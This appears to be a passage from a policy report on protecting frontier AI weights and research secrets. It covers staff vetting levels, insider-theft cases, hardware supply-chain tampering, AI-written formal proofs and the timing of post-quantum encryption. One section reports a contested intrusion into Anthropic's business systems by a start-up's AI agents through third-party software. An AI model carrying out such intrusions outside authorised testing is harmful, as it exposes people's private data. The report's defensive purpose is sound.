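A cap on outgoing data is only as reliable as the people who run it. Staff set the limit, sign the code that runs inside the enclave and approve each drive that leaves the building, and any of them could help steal the weights. This risk from people with legitimate access is called the insider threat. An insider may act for money, out of a grievance, or because a foreign state has recruited, deceived or threatened them.

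### Why a vetting programme takes so long

The schedule that works backwards from 2029 allows 18 months to get vetted staff in place. A developer might spend four months writing rules and settling legal questions, then four months recruiting and training six investigators. If each investigator can finish 40 full cases a year, the team would then need ten months to clear 200 people. These figures are illustrative, but they show that most of the delay comes from building the team and working through the queue, not from any single check.

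The SL5 draft standard calls for rescreening people in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months. For 200 people, that means about 15 cases a month, or three-quarters of what the six investigators can handle. Repeat checks may be quicker than first ones, but the developer still needs a permanent team.

Monitoring takes time to set up too. Thiergart and colleagues want the insider threat programme to bring together information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources, and to have the power to suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. Some of those signs, such as repeated conflicts with coworkers, are not technical. Analysts have to learn what normal work looks like before they can recognise anything unusual, and at a research company that changes every few months.

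Existing employees are harder to vet than new ones. A developer can make vetting a condition of a job offer, but people hired before the rules existed already have access and never agreed to give it up if they failed a check. Some may also have their own copies of sensitive files. *Security*, a talk on the SL5 Task Force's work, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' hardware. The developer can suspend people's access until it has vetted them, which could halt a training run, or let them keep working under extra controls, which the draft allows as provisional access.

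### The five sensitivity levels

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues divide staff access into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A developer assigns a level to every position, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and to the systems that guard them. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. The draft leaves the exact boundaries between levels to a separate framework document.

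Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a similar scale with more concrete examples. For most employees, the developer would only verify immigration status and check government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would get a closer review of their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny.

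The table shows how the draft's requirements build up.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background form, closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees | Also two-person approval and giving notice of travel |
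| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The background form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The government's form covers past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record. The private version would cover similar topics, but the company could check the answers only against sources that a private employer may legally use.

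The interval between rescreenings ranges from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. Staff are also rescreened when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a problem.

Thiergart and colleagues don't expect vetting to catch everyone, which is one reason they require two people to approve critical operations. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. The developer can enforce two-person approval by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone.

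### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. By then he had founded an AI company in China. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, so he stole research secrets rather than model weights.

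In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government.

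On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports that he was also fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. By October the US State Department had sanctioned Ding's company and four investment entities, and he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

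The second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that an engineer who had joined in July 2025 planted the device around 28 September, in a room he had no authority to enter. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. Police arrested him on 9 October.

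Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, report that a judge refused to release the worker before trial. Prosecutors argued that he might flee and that he appeared to have considerable support from a foreign government, since a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the worker's wife and son. His lawyers say that the official is a relative by marriage and that the family's original trip, for parental leave, was booked before the alleged bugging. The worker pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal.

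Neither case suggests that better checks at hiring would have been enough. Ding began copying files three years after he joined, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. The OpenAI engineer had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled.

Regular rescreening might not have helped either. If Google had rescreened Ding every 18 months from his hiring, it would have checked him in May 2022 and November 2023, and he did all the copying between those dates. Even at the strictest interval, 13 months, the OpenAI engineer would first have been rescreened in August 2026, a month before the alleged bugging.

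Other measures look more promising. Monitoring could flag an employee who uploads thousands of confidential pages to a personal account. At OpenAI, a stricter lock on the conference room might have helped more than a longer background form. But these are only two cases, and both involve people who got caught.

### What a private employer can't check

A company can't search the files of intelligence agencies, so it may hire someone the government already suspects. It also has trouble verifying records from countries whose authorities won't cooperate. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, which some US agencies use.

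State laws add further limits, and the draft lists three as possible obstacles to monitoring:

- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.
- The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds, including rights to see it and to have some of it deleted.
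- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which many secure doors use. People can sue over violations.

ICRAA causes the clearest conflict. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. An employee who receives their background report could learn what the investigators know and how they found it. A developer might avoid part of this problem by using its own investigators, but it would have to recruit them. The law also has a good purpose, since people need a way to correct mistakes in their background reports.

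California law also weakens the draft's restrictions on people who leave, because it voids most agreements that stop someone from working for a competitor. A developer can hold a former custodian to a promise of confidentiality, but it usually can't keep that person from joining a rival, where they could reveal much of what they know in ordinary conversation.

### Routes to stronger vetting

One of the draft's main open questions is whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting for sensitive AI work as an area where companies and government should cooperate, but not as one of its ten most important areas.

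One way to vet staff is to take on classified government work. Employees who need classified information for a contract can apply for security clearances, and government investigators can consult records that a company can't. In late 2024, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, top secret clearances for contractors' employees took about eight months on average, and secret clearances took between four and five. Planners will need newer figures, but a wait close to eight months would exceed the Task Force's six-month window.

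Clearances have other drawbacks for an AI developer. The government grants them for access to its own secrets, so a company can't request them just because its model is valuable. They are also generally limited to US citizens, which would exclude many researchers.

The government could instead help with vetting directly. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, tells the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists help with personnel vetting as possible support. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive information to themselves and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid some of the friction with ICRAA and could cover foreign staff. But the company couldn't judge the evidence, and the employee might have no way to challenge it.

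Congress could also override ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Just Security recommends keeping the override narrow so that other employees keep their protections.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for going further. Most US nuclear plants belong to companies, and most of their workers never handle classified information. But since 1986, federal law has required plant operators to send the FBI the fingerprints of people with unescorted access to the plant for a criminal record check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules also require a background investigation, a psychological assessment, drug and alcohol testing, and continued observation by supervisors and colleagues.

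This is probably the best long-term model for AI developers because it gives private employers access to government records without turning their staff into government contractors. But criminal record checks are better at finding people with criminal histories than at finding spies. AI also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write the rules and inspect companies. Creating one would take a new law and then detailed regulations, so a developer that wants vetted staff by mid-2028 can't rely on it.

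A practical plan is to build the strongest private programme the law allows while asking for government help. Most of the private work, including the list of sensitive jobs, the completed forms and the trained team, would remain useful if help arrived.

### How many people should have access

Simple arithmetic supports the RAND experts who wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens. If each person has the same independent chance *p* of turning against the company in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

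1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the table uses two assumed values.

| People with access | If p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% |

If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning, cutting access from 1,000 people to 20 reduces the risk that at least one will turn from 63 to 2 per cent. Vetting that halved each person's chance of turning, but left all 1,000 with access, would reduce the risk only to 39 per cent. Cutting access is also much faster than vetting.

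A foreign state might respond by concentrating on the 20 people who remain. But even if that made each of them ten times as likely to turn, the overall risk would be 18 per cent, still far below 63 per cent.

The stronger argument against such a deep cut is that 20 people may not be able to do the work. Keeping two people in one secure room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. A group in the low tens could staff two or three such rooms but would have nobody left for research. Overworked custodians might also start approving requests without reading them.

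If two-person approval means that a theft needs two willing insiders, and *p* is again 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least two among 200 people is just under 2 per cent, about the same as the risk from 20 people who can each act alone. The calculation is optimistic, because a state could recruit a pair, or one insider could trick an honest colleague into approving something. Still, it suggests that a developer could let well over 100 people work on the weights if it strictly enforced the second approval.

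People may also mean different things by "access". Few employees need to copy the weights. Many need to run the model, but most of them can do so through software that doesn't reveal the weights. A limit in the low tens seems reasonable for people who can copy or export the weights, but much too low if it covers everyone who works with the model.

The SL5 draft also makes it hard to keep the top tier small, because all work on the secure network takes place in Red Zones, where anyone below SenL-5 needs a constant escort. A developer with 300 researchers on the secure network would have to clear most of them to SenL-5 or hire many escorts. If one escort could watch five people, escorting all 300 at once would take 60 escorts. Separating permission to enter Red Zones from permission to handle the weights would solve much of this problem.

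### The cost to foreign staff and open research

Strict vetting falls most heavily on foreign researchers, and American AI companies depend on them. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China. A company that excluded these people would lose much of its talent, and some of them might join the rivals it was trying to keep out.

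A government order can have the same effect without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on a later model.

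Just Security recommends judging people mainly by their conduct and contacts. US rules for exporting defence technology already do something similar in certain cases, letting a company screen foreign employees for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there. Nationality would still matter in some jobs because US policy is to refuse defence export licences for Chinese nationals. A developer might have to keep those employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related information, but it wouldn't need to bar them from using models altogether.

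This approach is fairer than a ban and probably safer, since US citizens can also steal. But an innocent employee with parents in China will still have more contacts to report than a colleague whose family lives in Ohio, and may reasonably feel under suspicion.

Vetting and monitoring also affect staff who pose no threat. Researchers who can't discuss their work with another team may repeat that team's mistakes, and closely monitored staff may hesitate to report safety problems to outsiders. A developer can reduce these harms by limiting the strictest rules to a few jobs and protecting a confidential channel for complaints.

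Starting early also makes vetting less harsh. Investigators have time to obtain foreign records instead of rejecting people over gaps, employees can appeal mistakes, and managers can find other work for people who don't qualify or won't accept the restrictions. A company that has to vet its staff in a few weeks will be more tempted to use nationality as a shortcut.

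## Trusted suppliers, verified software and new encryption

Even if an AI developer vets its employees, it still depends on outsiders for its servers, network equipment and encryption devices, and for a lot of its software. Replacing the parts it can't trust has usually taken years. But AI models can now write code and mathematical proofs on a scale that human teams can't match, so some of this work may no longer need to start so early.

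### How attackers reach a part before delivery

An attacker can alter a product during design, manufacture or delivery. According to a leaked document from 2010, NSA staff intercepted network equipment bound for foreign customers, installed surveillance implants and sent the equipment on. Because it came from the real manufacturer, checking the brand and invoice wouldn't have revealed the implants.

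Software remains exposed to attack after delivery because suppliers keep updating it. Russian intelligence added malicious code to an update from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 organisations installed that update in 2020.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect hardware, test for counterfeits, and check where components came from and how the supplier configured them. The NIST catalogue they build on also mentions X-rays. These methods can catch a swapped or added component but are much less likely to catch a few altered circuits among billions.

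Inspecting a sample is also more likely to detect widespread tampering than a careful attacker's changes to a few machines. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 servers and thoroughly examines 300 of them, chosen at random. If an attacker has altered 100 servers, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only five were altered, the chance falls to 14 per cent. A state that wants access to one data centre may need to alter only a few machines.

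### Supplier lists and second sources

The draft standard therefore also covers the companies that supply the components. A developer sorts its components by how much damage each could do if compromised, then keeps a list of manufacturers qualified to supply the critical ones. It keeps assessing these manufacturers, and the NIST catalogue suggests that such reviews cover foreign ownership and influence. The developer also assigns a sensitivity level to outside engineers who work on critical components, as it does to its own staff.

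Most of the delay comes from the suppliers' own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want checks to extend to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers", companies that the developer has no contract with and may not know about.

A second source, meaning another company that can provide the same part, lets a developer drop a supplier it no longer trusts without stopping work. It can also raise or lower the risk of a breach, depending on how the developer combines the two products. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising each supplier. If the attacker has to get through both products, as with the draft's two encryption devices in series, the chance of success is 0.25 per cent. If the developer buys half its servers from each company and either kind gives the attacker a way in, the chance is nearly 10 per cent, about twice the risk with one supplier.

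Some parts, particularly AI accelerators, may have no second source, and the draft allows other precautions where the market offers too little choice. It recommends custom development for critical parts that no outside company can supply at an acceptable risk. The developer then takes on a long-term commitment to maintain the part itself, and has to keep the source code, build scripts and tests to do so.

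### Why contracts come before orders

A developer has the most influence over a supplier before placing an order, because the supplier has little reason to make concessions afterwards. The contract can give the developer the right to receive design documents and factory test results, and to reject a delivery that fails the developer's own tests. It can also require the supplier to fix flaws by an agreed process.

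The supplier also has to write the same terms into its contracts with subcontractors. If it takes six months to agree terms with the developer and another nine to renegotiate with its component makers, the developer must open talks by October 2026 to order equipment in January 2028. A developer that orders first and negotiates later may end up with equipment whose origins nobody was obliged to record.

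AI tools can probably help with paperwork, such as comparing parts lists or reading thousands of pages of supplier documents, but there is little sign that they shorten negotiations, factory visits or the wait for a new supplier to prove itself.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Developers also depend on suppliers for everyday office software. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources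 and IT systems among those affected. Cathedral said it had reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary on the news site AiSeek, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed off the access the same day.

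Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident, because a start-up like Cathedral gains attention from a dramatic break-in and Anthropic's customers want reassurance.

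Even by Anthropic's account, a flaw in another company's product let outsiders into its internal systems. They didn't get the weights, which supports keeping weights on separate networks. But salary details and private messages could help a foreign state decide which employee to approach. A company also can't rely on annual reviews of its software suppliers when an AI agent can find a new way in within half a day.

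### Proving that software is secure

AI has also made it much easier to find flaws in shared software. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found 90.6 per cent to be real. According to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), the bottleneck is confirming, ranking and fixing flaws. Attackers can run similar searches and need only one unfixed flaw.

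Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than ordinary testing, which checks only some inputs. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory, for every input the proof covers. Category, a company that verifies parts of the Monad blockchain, describes finding bugs through this work that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

A verification project begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. It also needs a model of the machine that defines the effect of each instruction. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification on that machine, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this process suits AI very well. A language model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

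Most software used to take far too much work to verify. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). Verifying it took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The work on seL4 has continued because each type of processor needs its own proofs. Proofcraft (2026), which does much of this work, proved in 2024 that the kernel meets its specification on 64-bit Arm chips. In 2025 it proved that one program can't change another's data without permission. It took until August 2026 to finish the proof that one program can't read another's data without permission.

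### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The team started from small test programs in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned 239 of these tests into statements about every permitted input. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted them. The proofs cover the compiled program, which is what a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

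| | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs that call the libraries | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check | Whether its results are correct, unless the test checks them, and whether it keeps secrets |
| Input | Anything under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
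| Machine | A program doing one thing at a time, with fixed memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V chip | Versions for other chips, programs that run several tasks at once, and hardware faults |

Claude also found and fixed bugs, so some proofs apply to the repaired code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, reports hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including one in a widely used library that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. It puts the proofs at some 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions and about 180 million lines in total, more than any human team could have written in a few weeks.

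The seL4 proofs took twenty person-years for one kernel and Claude's took a few weeks for 123 libraries, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires and keeps programs apart. Most of Claude's proofs show only that certain programs don't crash, though OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the official specification.

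A result closer to seL4 came in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the unmodified compiled code and cover secrecy and authentication, which matter more to an AI developer than the absence of crashes. AI has therefore reduced the work of proving strong properties as well as simple ones.

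### The parts of verification that are still slow

The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, and the proof checker can check them automatically. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. If one of those lines is wrong, the proof may be valid but irrelevant. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to choosing and writing these statements.

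In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly. Their agents built proofs over 1,595 working sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. The choice of which property to prove also matters, because a proof of memory safety doesn't rule out a backdoor, which can let an attacker in without crashing the program or corrupting memory. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in liblzma, planted by someone who had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust.

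A proof also guarantees only what it covers. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of zlib, and a researcher writing on kirancodes.me then found a memory overflow in the unverified software it ran on. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things. A developer buying formally verified software should have the contract name the exact property proved, the version of the code and every part the proof assumes is correct.

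Many data centre servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V chips in the Anthropic project. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what he believes is the first published proof covering an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish. This is an important step, but the proof covers far less than a whole server.

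Verifying very large systems is still out of reach. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython, the main implementation of Python, into the proof language Lean and prove facts about it. By November 2026 the agents had covered 16 per cent of it. They had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

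A developer doesn't need to verify everything it runs and could begin with the software that guards the boundary of a weight enclave and the small set of programs that its accelerators may execute. Work on verifying accelerator programs has started. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that a company called SF-Tensor is defining NVIDIA's low-level accelerator language in Lean so that it can prove programs correct. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked formal verification ninth in importance and gave preventing unauthorised copying as an example of its use.

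In a June presentation published by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, a Microsoft engineer said of the company's encryption library, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Developers may no longer need to start years in advance to verify a small, well-defined program. But they still have to decide what the program must never do, and keep its design simple enough for people to state that precisely.

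### Why new encryption has to come before the threat

Two computers that communicate securely usually begin by agreeing on a secret key, using a method such as RSA. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find them quickly. Post-quantum encryption uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

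An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and wait. When a way to break the old method arrives, the recordings become readable, and changing the encryption at that point does nothing for them. The date of need is therefore earlier than the date of the attack:

latest date to switch = date the old method fails − years the data must stay secret

If attackers will be able to break a developer's encryption on 1 January 2032, and the developer's messages must stay secret for five years, it must finish switching to new encryption by 1 January 2027. If the switch takes three years, it had to start by 1 January 2024.

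An AI developer's most exposed traffic includes copies of weights sent between sites and data sent between a secure data centre and the developer's offices. A model may lose much of its commercial value within a few years, but its weights will stay sensitive for longer if they can help someone build a weapon, as will staff background files. In the meantime, the developer can protect a few vital links by delivering secret keys by hand, because the ciphers that encrypt the data are much less vulnerable to quantum computers than the usual ways of exchanging keys over a network.

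Digital signatures, which prove who issued a message or a program, have a different deadline. Recording traffic now doesn't help an attacker, who can use a forged signature only after becoming able to make one. But if an accelerator's permanent start-up code accepts only old signatures, a developer that keeps the chip until 2033 depends on them until then. Developers should therefore discuss post-quantum signatures with chip makers in the same early talks as the other security features.

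### What the discoveries of autumn 2026 changed

The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in September on ordinary computers. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the help of the company's AI agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines.

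Weis said many organisations with large numbers of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the best published method, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit key. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit key. The result is therefore urgent for anyone with forgotten 1,024-bit keys in old equipment, but it doesn't make 2,048-bit keys breakable.

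The replacement encryption also came under attack. Most new encryption standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Certain problems on these grids seem very hard to solve. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

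The attack is a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

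The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use led US officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't judge how serious those discoveries are.

Developers should combine an old encryption method with a new one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. They shouldn't wait until the mathematics behind the new methods is settled, because attackers can record today's traffic and decrypt it later. They should also buy equipment that lets them change methods. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which doesn't rely on lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

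### The official deadlines

Governments published most of their migration dates in 2024 and 2025:

| Body | Date | What it expects |
|---|---|---|
| US NSA, for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases support post-quantum methods, with some exceptions |
| US NSA | End of 2030 | Organisations phase out equipment that can't support them |
| US NSA | End of 2031 | Organisations use the new methods, with some exceptions |
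| US NIST, in a 2024 draft | After 2030 | Organisations avoid 2,048-bit RSA and methods of similar strength |
| US NIST, in the same draft | After 2035 | Organisations stop using RSA and the related older methods altogether |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2028 | Organisations have found their old encryption and made a plan |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2031 | They have replaced it in the most important systems |
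| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2035 | They have replaced it everywhere |

These dates were set before the discoveries of autumn 2026, and the recent US warning may lead agencies to bring them forward. They don't generally bind private AI developers, though a developer that sells to national security customers will have to meet the NSA's. The 2027 date also helps other developers, because it gives manufacturers a reason to offer suitable equipment. But a developer whose secrets must stay protected for many years should treat 2035 as too late.

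### Which lead times AI has shortened

Lead times have shortened most clearly for verified software, because AI can write proofs that a machine can check, so developers don't have to wait for anyone else. The lead time for finding trusted suppliers has hardly changed, and AI-assisted attackers make a poorly chosen supplier more dangerous.

AI can speed up only part of the switch to new encryption. It can search a company's code for old encryption methods, rewrite the software and help verify the result, and the Signal proofs already cover a post-quantum method for agreeing keys. But people still have to replace encryption devices, get new ones through official testing and persuade business partners to switch. Suppose a migration takes 24 months, with 6 for software and 18 for equipment. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast, the total falls only to 18.6 months.

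AI has probably also brought forward the date when developers will need the new encryption, though nobody knows by how much. A developer could reasonably leave some software proofs until 2027 or 2028, when they may be cheaper still, but it should start finding its old keys and writing post-quantum requirements into its equipment contracts now.

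## Research secrets, which cannot be recalled once they leak

Stolen weights lose much of their value when better models come out, but a rival can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains until better methods replace it. Protecting methods also requires a company to change how it does research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include three kinds of method among these secrets. The first improves training, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data. The second improves a model cheaply after its main training, for example by using people's ratings of its answers. The third makes a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit from any of these methods, whereas stolen weights are useful almost immediately. But a thief who has those resources can use a stolen method in successive generations of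 models.

### Aschenbrenner's argument about timing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI developers needed to protect their secrets immediately, because researchers would discover the methods behind a model that could automate AI research years before anyone trained it. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, but that weights would become critical once such a model existed, because a thief could use it to catch up.

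He also put a high value on those methods. Training had been getting more efficient by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. At that rate, four years of secret improvements would be worth as much as having 100 times the computing power.

Aschenbrenner also wanted work on protecting weights to start immediately, because it would take new hardware, different data centres and several rounds of trial and error. Work on protecting secrets and weights may have to start at the same time, even if the secrets need protection first. Suppose researchers will discover a method in 2027 and use it to train a critical model in 2029. If protection takes one year to set up for the method and three years for the weights, both projects have to start in 2026.

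Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that graphite could probably be used in a reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. German physicists then made a faulty measurement, had no published result to check it against, and chose heavy water instead. The German project had other problems, so secrecy may have mattered less than Aschenbrenner suggests, but the case shows how valuable a single measurement can be.

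Aschenbrenner predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. Chinese companies did adopt some of the most important new methods in that period, but they could have done so without stealing anything.

### How quickly methods spread anyway

The best test is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 and released its first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

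Methods spread through gossip and job changes, and competitors also reconstruct them from public information. A release shows competitors that an approach works, which makes them willing to spend heavily on it. OpenAI's secrecy about reasoning models therefore seems to have protected its lead for about ten months before the release and a few months afterwards.

Other secrets have not lasted as long. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew DeepMind's "Chinchilla" results before DeepMind published them. The results showed how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Buck guesses that access to one company's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate is for information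 that helps make AI safe, so it may understate what a competitor would gain.

Buck also doubts that the leading companies have many important technical secrets, because open-weight models aren't far behind even though their developers have less computing power. Anyone can inspect such a model's architecture, and its developers often explain much of the training, though they usually keep the mix of training data secret.

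Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what private methods are worth. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and divided each model's performance into four parts:

performance = computing power + progress shared by the field + the developer's own methods + a remainder specific to the model

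Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Training compute for the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Private methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

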